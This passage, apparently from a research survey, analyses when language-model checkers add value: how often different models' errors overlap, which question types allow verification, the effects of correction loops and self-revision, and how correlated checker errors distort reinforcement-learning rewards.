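Checking may still save compute, since the system called gpt-oss-120b only when the small solver's samples disagreed, which happened on 26% of GSM8K problems, 62% of MATH-500 and 90% of JEEBench. But a fair comparison would have the stronger model solve those same problems instead of judging the weaker model's answers. A checking call on GSM8K used about 4,000 tokens, more than the 2,400 that the small solver used for all four of its solutions, so it isn't obvious that the stronger model would use less compute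 checking than solving.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested methods that choose among the answers of several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These methods rarely beat the best single model without a reliable signal of which model to use for each question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

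However, if the stronger model is the solver, its answers go unchecked, and the strongest model available has no stronger model to check it. Tools or people can still check its answers, but another model is useful mainly because it makes different mistakes.

### What an equally strong model adds

In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) measured how often different checks repeat a wrong answer. The study tested eight open-weight models from four families, from Ministral 3 8B to Mistral Large 3, on six sets of 1,000 questions. It paired each model with one of similar size from another family. The two models in a pair served as each other's peers, so solvers and peers had exactly the same average accuracy. This largely separates the effect of a checker's independence from the effect of its strength.

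Chejarla compared the model's top answer with a new answer, which came from asking the same model again with some randomness, asking it again with a reworded prompt, or asking the peer. None of these checks showed the top answer to the checker. The reworded prompts changed how the model approached the question, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for the equations first.

The table shows how often each check repeated the solver's answer when that answer was wrong. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio of an agreement, calculated from the published averages. This is the rate at which the check repeated right answers divided by the rate at which it repeated wrong ones.

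| Questions | Same model, resampled | Same model, reworded prompt | Peer | Ratio, resample | Ratio, peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46% | 43% | 32% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 43% | 39% | 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| MMLU | 72% | 54% | 44% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77% | 49% | 41% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | 46% | 37% | 22% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) | 41% | 27% | 19% | 2.0 | 3.5 |

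The peer repeated the fewest mistakes on every set. The rates on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are high partly because the questions are multiple choice, and two models that are both wrong are more likely to pick the same answer when there are only a few wrong options.

An independent checker is therefore useful even when it is no more accurate than the model it checks. Agreement from an equally accurate peer multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 2 to 4, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 for agreement from a second sample of the same model. Both effects are modest next to the ratios of 12 to 49 when gpt-oss-120b checked much weaker solvers, though the tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

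In Chejarla's study, too, stronger models were better checkers. When every model from another family served as a checker, not just the assigned peer, the average AUROC was 0.843 for checkers stronger than the solver and 0.799 for weaker ones. GLM 5, the most accurate of the eight models, benefited least because all of its possible checkers were weaker.

Checking an answer with both a reworded prompt and a peer model worked better than either check alone. When the system accepted an answer only if both checks agreed with it, it accepted 70% of answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. The combined check used three calls, including the one that produced the original answer, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ten samples from a single model did. However, 16% of the wrong answers passed both checks.

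### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models. On the Colombian law questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

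Other researchers measure how strongly errors correlate across questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work in which human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

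Models' errors can be correlated because some questions are harder than others, even if the models haven't learned the same falsehood. The problem for someone relying on a second model is similar either way, because the checker is most likely to be wrong when the solver is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

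$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many ambiguous sentences, so the figures may be better for questions with clear answers.

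#### Does it help to choose a different family?

Choosing a checker from another model family, as is often advised, seems to reduce the overlap in errors only a little. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder exam-style test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. For the numerical estimates, correlations were not clearly higher within families than across them.

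Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a small drop in correlation may matter less than the checker's own accuracy. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims separately. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

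$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, this share was slightly higher for cross-family pairs.

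The formula can also compare a more independent checker with a more accurate one. Suppose a solver accepts 20% of false claims.

| Checker | False claims the checker accepts | Error correlation with solver | Solver's errors that the checker repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |

In this example, halving the checker's error rate helps about twice as much as switching to an equally accurate checker from another family. The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same as the checker improves. It also applies to models judging the same claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model judges an answer the other wrote.

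This fits the results of Agrawal and colleagues and of Chejarla reasonably well. Choosing a checker from a different model family helps when the candidates are equally accurate, but a difference in family isn't a good reason to choose a much weaker checker.

### Tests with 2026 frontier models

Most of the controlled comparisons above used open models, but a few newer studies include leading closed ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among several models to choose between candidate solutions, which beat using a single checker model on all seven benchmarks. The agreement remained informative when the panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, so strong models still make different enough mistakes to be useful to one another. However, the study compares a panel with one checker, so it doesn't show how much a single second model would add.

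Song compared self-review with review by another model more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. With the same prompt, Claude scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 27.0%.

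The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's greater strength as a reviewer could again explain much of the gain over two Claude reviews.

The planted errors also make this a weak test of shared blind spots. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted them on instruction, whereas a self-check is most likely to miss a model's unintended mistakes. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because it matched Korean keywords and most of Claude's first-round reviews were in English.

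Frontier models can also be too strict as checkers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. For every model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, the programs wrongly rejected valid solutions more often than they accepted invalid ones. They accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. Writing a test program is a different task from judging an answer, but a developer who replaces a lenient self-check with a checker this strict may catch more errors and still reject many correct answers.

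## For which kinds of question does confirmation fail?

A better checker catches more errors, but how much any checker can catch also depends on the question. Some answers can be tested without already knowing the solution, but when that isn't possible, asking the checker to confirm an answer amounts to asking the original question again.

### A Sudoku grid and a date

A checker can verify a completed Sudoku puzzle without solving it, by confirming that the printed digits haven't changed and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A grid that passes is correct. If a row has two 7s, the grid is wrong, however convincing the solver's explanation is.

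Suppose a solver is asked when a small town opened its first railway station and answers 1887. A checker could rule out 1787, because passenger railways didn't exist yet. But to rule out 1887 in favour of 1884, it would have to recall the date, in which case it could have answered the question itself. General plausibility doesn't help much, since the solver probably relied on it to arrive at 1887. Recognising a date can be a little easier than recalling it, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts, but a model working from memory can't test the date independently, as it could with a search engine.

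### Which tasks gained from checking?

Lu and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested 21 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Verifier gains were higher on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on GPQA, CommonsenseQA, matrix multiplication, and the science and social science parts of MMLU. The divide appeared whether models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family or those of models from other families, although self-checking gained little on any task.

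3SAT is the problem of finding a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Checking a proposal means substituting the values and reading through the formula once. As the formula grows, the time known methods take to find a solution can grow exponentially, while the time to check one grows far more slowly.

The test problems were small, however. The formulas had at most eight variables, which allow only 256 combinations, and the Sudoku grids had 12 empty cells. The gap between solving and checking was therefore much narrower than in the theory, and the benefit might be bigger on larger problems.

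The reason school mathematics also gained is less obvious. A checker can substitute some answers back into the problem, but it often has to redo the calculation. The AIME results also departed from the general trend, and Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on similar problems. The test used competition problems going back to 1983, so a checker may sometimes have recalled the answer from training.

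#### Why matrix multiplication gained less

Like Sudoku, matrix multiplication needs no outside knowledge, but it differs in that the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again. For the 4-by-4 matrices in this test, that takes 64 multiplications, as many as solving the problem.

Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut, but there is one. The first row of $A$ in their example is $(0, 1, 1, 4)$, and the rows of $B$ add up to $8$, $-1$, $-4$ and $5$. The first row of the product must therefore add up to

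$$0 \times 8 + 1 \times (-1) + 1 \times (-4) + 4 \times 5 = 15$$

The correct row is $(12, 17, -19, 5)$, which does add up to 15. This check takes four multiplications instead of 16 and catches any single wrong entry, but it misses two errors that cancel out. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds turned the idea into a test that adds up a random selection of columns instead of all of them. Each run catches a wrong product at least half the time.

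A model that doesn't use the shortcut has to repeat the whole calculation, with the same opportunities for error, so the low gain doesn't show that matrix products are inherently hard to check.

### Hard questions and strong solvers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effect of a question's difficulty from that of the solver's ability. They used 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fourteen open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, served as both solvers and checkers. The researchers had each model attempt every problem 64 times and measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The checkers saw full solutions and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

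Checkers approved correct answers less often on hard problems than on easy ones, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. A checker's approval is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the problem is hard.

One reason is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The models got this right only 7.5% of the time on average, but the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as the checker, got 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

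#### Better solvers make more convincing mistakes

The solver's ability mainly affected how the verifier judged wrong answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it approved every correct solution, the likelihood ratio of its approval would be at most 3.1 for the weaker solver and 1.2 for the stronger one.

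Strong models' mistakes are harder to see, and not only because these models fail on harder problems, since the comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. One problem was to find the chance that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and calculated the right answer, 26/36.

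GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2, but made no other mistake and reached 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B approved this solution, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking the weaker model's solution.

A weak solver can benefit more from a checker than a strong solver does. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

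A stronger checker doesn't always help much. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o helped most on medium-difficulty problems with weak or middling solvers. On very easy and very hard problems, both checkers improved accuracy by about 10 points or less. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 as checkers became more capable. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a coin flip scores 0.5.

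Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models were better at rejecting wrong answers on easier problems, but they still missed more of the strong solvers' errors. Many of these problems would be easy for newer frontier models, so the exact figures won't apply to them. Strong solvers' mistakes may still be hard to catch, but on harder problems.

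### Can checking be less accurate than solving?

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. This held across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

The result is surprising because, when a question has only one correct answer, any model that can solve it can also check it. The model works out its own answer and approves the proposed answer only if the two match. Its verdict is right whenever its own answer is right, and may be right even when its own answer is wrong, because it can still reject a different wrong answer.

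Let $a$ be the share of questions that the checker solves correctly, $p$ the share of proposed answers that are correct, and $m$ the chance that a wrong answer from the checker matches the wrong answer it is shown. If the checker solves equally well whichever answer it is shown, then

$$\text{verdict accuracy} = a + (1-p)(1-a)(1-m) \ \ge\ a$$

For example, a checker that solves 80% of questions should judge at least 80% of proposals correctly. If half the proposals are correct and $m$ is 0.5, it should judge 85% correctly.

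A model that checks less accurately than it solves must sometimes be judging solutions without this method, as Qwen2.5-72B apparently did with the prime numbers. The paper's other findings fit this explanation. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

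The same reasoning explains why Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems with few answer options. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always gets it wrong. It rejects every correct proposal and approves a wrong one half the time, because there are only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, which is worse than a coin flip but better than its solving accuracy of zero. With ten options, it approves a wrong proposal only one time in nine, and its balanced accuracy rises to 0.44.

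So the two studies are compatible. Solving ability helps a checker only if the checker uses it, and on hard questions the checker may have little of it.

### Popular misconceptions

Solving and comparing works best when mistakes differ. With the same symbols, the likelihood ratio of an approval is

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)\,m}$$

If a checker solves 60% of questions and 10% of its wrong answers match the solver's, it approves 4% of wrong proposals, and its approval has a likelihood ratio of 15. If 90% of its wrong answers match, it approves 36% of wrong proposals, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

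Slips in long calculations can produce many different wrong numbers, but popular misconceptions lead many people, and the models trained on their writing, to the same wrong answer. For example, two models that get Australia's capital wrong will probably both say Sydney.

In Phalod's tests, the check ranked answers less well on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge for four of the five small models. This result fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misconceptions.

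### Questions with several correct answers

Comparing answers can also mislead when more than one answer is correct. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. If a solver asked to name one winner says Perl and the checker independently says Reines, comparing the two would wrongly flag a disagreement. A confirming check avoids this problem because the checker only has to judge whether Perl is correct.

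*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement | Average P(True) |
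|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% |

The model was more accurate on questions with more correct answers, but its samples agreed less because it alternated between those answers. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one correct answer, but 26 points below it on questions with six. The drop was larger in bigger models, at 15 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model knowing more of the correct answers.

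P(True) stayed much steadier. It was 31 points too high on questions with one correct answer and 14 points too high on questions with six. This overestimate shrank because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence, not because the check became much better calibrated.

Steady confidence also didn't mean that a method ranked correct answers above wrong ones well. On questions with one correct answer, AUROC was 0.80 for agreement and 0.73 for P(True). When Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, agreement fell to 0.75 and P(True) to 0.67. Showing the checker other sampled answers alongside the proposed one raised its AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.71, but also raised average confidence to about 88%, 40 points too high on the questions with one correct answer.

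The general trend of rising accuracy and falling confidence also appeared in the Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All the questions asked for short factual answers and came with a complete list of correct ones, so the results may not apply to advice or essays, where nobody can list every good answer.

### Questions about images

The checkers in the VeriMap audit approved most wrong answers about medical images, even though an image, like a Sudoku puzzle, gives the checker something to test the answer against. Jin and colleagues divided the questions into seven types: the kind of scan, anatomy, location, measurement, disease classification, differential diagnosis (choosing between several possible conditions) and causal explanation.

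An earlier version of the audit used six open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3. Checkers did best on measurement questions, which include counting and estimating size, but even the better results there had false acceptance rates of roughly 50% to 70%. For differential diagnosis, several models approved 95% to 100% of wrong answers. In the current version, results for the seven question types overlap and no type is uniformly reliable or unreliable, so this ordering is at best a tendency.

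The earlier version also reports that a checker's odds of error were 57 times as high when the solver was wrong. This ratio was lowest for measurement and highest for recognising the kind of scan, which sounds like one of the easier tasks. But a checker can produce a ratio this large just by being lenient. One that approved 90% of answers at random would approve 90% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, giving an odds ratio of 81. The ratio alone therefore can't show that the checker and the solver share specific blind spots.

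When a medical model of the same size replaced the self-check, false acceptance fell by about 20 points in one pair of models and 40 in the other for differential diagnosis and disease classification. It fell by only 8 to 14 points for questions about location and the kind of scan. Checking with other models instead of the solver lowered false acceptance by about 12 to 20 points on average, so only the 40-point drop clearly suggests a benefit from medical training. The medical checkers still approved more than half of the wrong answers for every type of question.

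The gap of 22 to 34 points between medical and general images supports the same conclusion, because general images show more familiar things. But the questions in general benchmarks may also be easier, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of medical knowledge alone.

### Results by type of question

Forecasts are an extreme case because nobody can test the answer until the event happens. Approval from another model may add little, because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated. Open-ended research varies more, since only some results come with a proof or an experiment to repeat. In the table, a dash means that none of these studies ran a confirming check on that type of question.

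| Type of question | What the check can add | Measured result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku and 3SAT | A direct test of the rules | Higher verifier gains (Lu and colleagues) | 21 open models, 0.5–72 billion parameters |
| School and competition mathematics | Substitution or recalculation | Higher verifier gains (Lu and colleagues); one checker approved 32% of a weak solver's errors and 83% of a strong solver's (Zhou and colleagues) | The same 21 models; Qwen2.5-72B checking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B |
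| Matrix products | The same calculation again, unless the checker uses a shortcut | Lower verifier gains (Lu and colleagues) | The same 21 models |
| Factual and specialist knowledge | Another attempt to recall or recognise the answer | Lower verifier gains (Lu and colleagues) | The same 21 models |
| Hard reasoning with few options | The checker's own answer, which is often wrong | Balanced accuracy below 0.5 (Zhou and colleagues) | 14 open models, 2–72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o |
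| Popular misconceptions | Little, if the checker has learned the same misconception | AUROC of 0.36–0.67 on TruthfulQA (Phalod) | 5 open models, 1.1–8 billion parameters |
| Several correct answers | A judgment of one answer, whatever the alternatives | AUROC of 0.67 on mixed questions, compared with 0.75 for agreement (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Measurement in medical images | A count or size to check again | False acceptance of about 50–70% in the better cases (Jin and colleagues) | 6 open vision-language models |
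| Differential diagnosis from medical images | Another look, limited by medical knowledge | False acceptance of 95–100% for several models (Jin and colleagues) | The same 6 models |
| General images | Another look at more familiar content | False acceptance 22–34 points lower than on medical images (Jin and colleagues) | 5 open vision-language models |
| Forecasting | No direct test until the event happens | — | — |
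| Open-ended research | A test only if the result comes with one | — | — |

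## What happens when the verdict is fed back to the model?

Many systems send the checker's verdict back to the solver and let it try again, so a mistaken verdict can affect what the solver does next. The solver keeps or revises its answer, and the checker approves or rejects the result. This usually repeats until the checker approves or the system runs out of rounds.

Suppose the lenient checker from the earlier examples judges 100 answers, 60 of them right. It approves 57 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and the system leaves all 85 unchanged. Of the 15 it rejects, 12 are wrong. If revision corrects a third of the rejected wrong answers and spoils a third of the rejected right ones, it fixes four answers and spoils one, which raises accuracy to 63%. The checker then judges the 15 revised answers and approves about 12 of them. About 97 answers are now approved, but only 65% of them are right,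 down from 67% after the first check. The 28 wrong answers that passed the first check are never corrected, because the system revises only rejected answers.

A false rejection can lead the solver to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the checker can then approve the wrong answer. The paper's stress test on GSM8K used a deliberately mismatched repair prompt with Qwen2.5-3B. Five rounds of repair, regardless of the verdicts, cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. When the loop stopped as soon as most of eight verdicts were approvals, accuracy was 69.0%. Stopping on even weak verdicts therefore prevented most of the damage, though the system would have done about as well with no repair. In a setting more favourable to repair, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

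*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about crash data that also shows both failures. Its checker approved 225 of 242 correct outputs but also 33 of 55 wrong ones, so 60% of the errors never received corrective feedback. When the developers combined a checker with fixed rules and a vote among five candidates, the system corrected six wrong answers but made 23 correct ones wrong.

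For feedback to help, a correct rejection also has to lead to a better answer. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of programs that draw diagrams, recommends measuring a checker's verdicts and its advice separately, because a checker can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Five rounds in the VeriMap audit

Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop with the six small vision-language models and five medical datasets from their audit. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a fresh context, then received the verdict and explanation before answering again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

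Most false approvals came early. The share of initially wrong answers with at least one false approval rose by only 9 to 15 percentage points over the later rounds. In a separate analysis of two of the datasets, this share reached 75.9% to 98.5% by the fifth round, depending on the model.

Rejections didn't help much either. On the dataset where the fewest errors ended with the checker's approval, at least 27% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had not been approved.

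Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Given how few wrong answers the loop corrected, it must have changed roughly 8% to 15% of the initially correct answers to wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a request for "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was an approval. In the two-dataset analysis, accuracy fell for five of the six models, with the largest drop, 17.2 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B.

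False approvals probably explain only part of why the models failed to correct errors. In the audit's blind re-solving test, the models seldom corrected an error even when they saw neither their first answer nor a verdict. A stricter check, MirageCheck, kept the loop's accuracy close to its starting level but didn't raise it. Jin and colleagues didn't run a loop without verdicts, so their results don't show how many corrections the false approvals prevented.

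### How can a model be both stubborn and easily swayed?

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B tended both to keep wrong answers and to abandon right ones, which seem to be opposite problems. Their experiment showed or hid the model's first answer before giving it advice from a fictitious adviser. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

The model never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it. When the advice disagreed, the model changed 39.2% of its visible answers and 85.0% of its hidden ones.

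With two options, a model that weighed the advice correctly would switch only if its confidence in its first answer was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far too readily when its answer was hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below this confidence | Switched at least half the time below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

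The result in the first row is the most striking. An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip, so a model with 70% confidence should have ignored the advice, but it usually gave up its answer.

The two tendencies have opposite effects on the model's confidence, and the prompt affects which one is stronger. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%. When the answer was hidden, the model overreacted to opposing advice by an average factor of 2.6, which would lower its confidence to about 37% and make it switch. When the answer was visible, the factor was 2.0 after correcting for the boost from seeing it. Confidence would then fall by 34 points, but the boost would add back 21, so the model would end at 67% and keep its answer.

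GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. The researchers couldn't measure whether the reasoning model o1-preview overreacted to advice because they couldn't read its probabilities.

A correction loop often shows the solver its previous answer together with the verdict. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model never changed its answer when that answer was visible and a fictitious adviser agreed with it. This suggests that a false approval could make an error much harder to correct. The effect of a rejection is harder to predict from these results, because the adviser gave no reasons, while a checker often explains its objections.

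### Can models correct themselves without outside help?

Early studies reported large gains from asking models to review and revise their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A check against the correct answers never approves an error or rejects a correct answer.

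With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But these questions have five options, and the model had up to two chances to revise. Guessing at random among the options it had not yet tried would have corrected half of its errors and raised accuracy to 87.9%. Nearly all the gain could therefore have come from knowing which answers were wrong.

When GPT-3.5 wasn't given the correct answers, its accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2-70B's from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

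#### What has changed since 2023?

Newer studies find that self-correction sometimes works, depending on the task and on how often the model's first answer was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning.

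Let $a$ be the initial accuracy, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = (1-a)R - aH$$

Revision helps only if $a$ is below $R/(R+H)$, because a more accurate solver has more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The table applies the formula to examples from both studies. SAT is the general form of 3SAT. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions, used here in multiple-choice form.

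| Test and model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Revision helps below | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 points |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 points |
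| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 37% | +1.2 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with so many more right answers. The smaller model's initial score is suspiciously low for school mathematics, so some of its gain may have come from a second chance to finish or format its answers. Zhang warns that such details can change what a test measures, and could recheck only two of the 82 results using the original paired records.

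Revision helped most clearly on SAT, where it eliminated an average of 66% of the errors across the five models that Stav and colleagues tested. This fits the advantage of checking on 3SAT and Sudoku. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost most of its few right answers and gained slightly more new ones than it lost, which looks more like answering again than finding mistakes.

The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while prompts that urged models to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

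A more structured check can do much better on mathematics. *BiVerify* (2026) combines forward checks of a solution with backward checks that start from its answer. It corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. Another 27 wrong answers were corrected along the way but were wrong again by the end, so a loop that helps overall can still lose a correction by continuing too long.

#### Can a system block only the bad revisions?

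A system could try to keep the revisions that help and undo the rest, but this is difficult. A revision is harmful when the original answer was right, so deciding whether to undo it requires the same judgment as a confirming check of that answer (Hu, 2026, *One Axis, No Brake*).

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It was then shown that three other models had given the opposite answer, and it switched to theirs. To block this change, the system would have had to identify the first answer as correct.

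Across six families of open models, signals such as stated confidence and internal activations separated right first answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. Hu altered the models' activations to raise or lower their confidence in their answers. This changed how often they revised, but good and bad revisions increased or decreased together. The limit applies to information the model already has, so new evidence could still help a system choose between the answers.

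### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers can also use verdicts to train the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Random errors by the checker weaken this signal but don't necessarily reverse it. If the lenient checker's errors are independent, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.70 and a right one earns 0.95, so training still favours right answers. But suppose five of eight answers share a mistake that the checker always approves, while the other three contain a different mistake that it rejects. The average reward is 0.625, and the five approved answers score above it, so training makes their mistake more likely. Averaging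 over more answers to the same question doesn't remove the checker's error, because the checker makes it every time.

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured this dependence in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530. Eight verdicts were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges.

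Adding more checkers wouldn't necessarily help, because the dependence is between answers to the same question, not between checkers.

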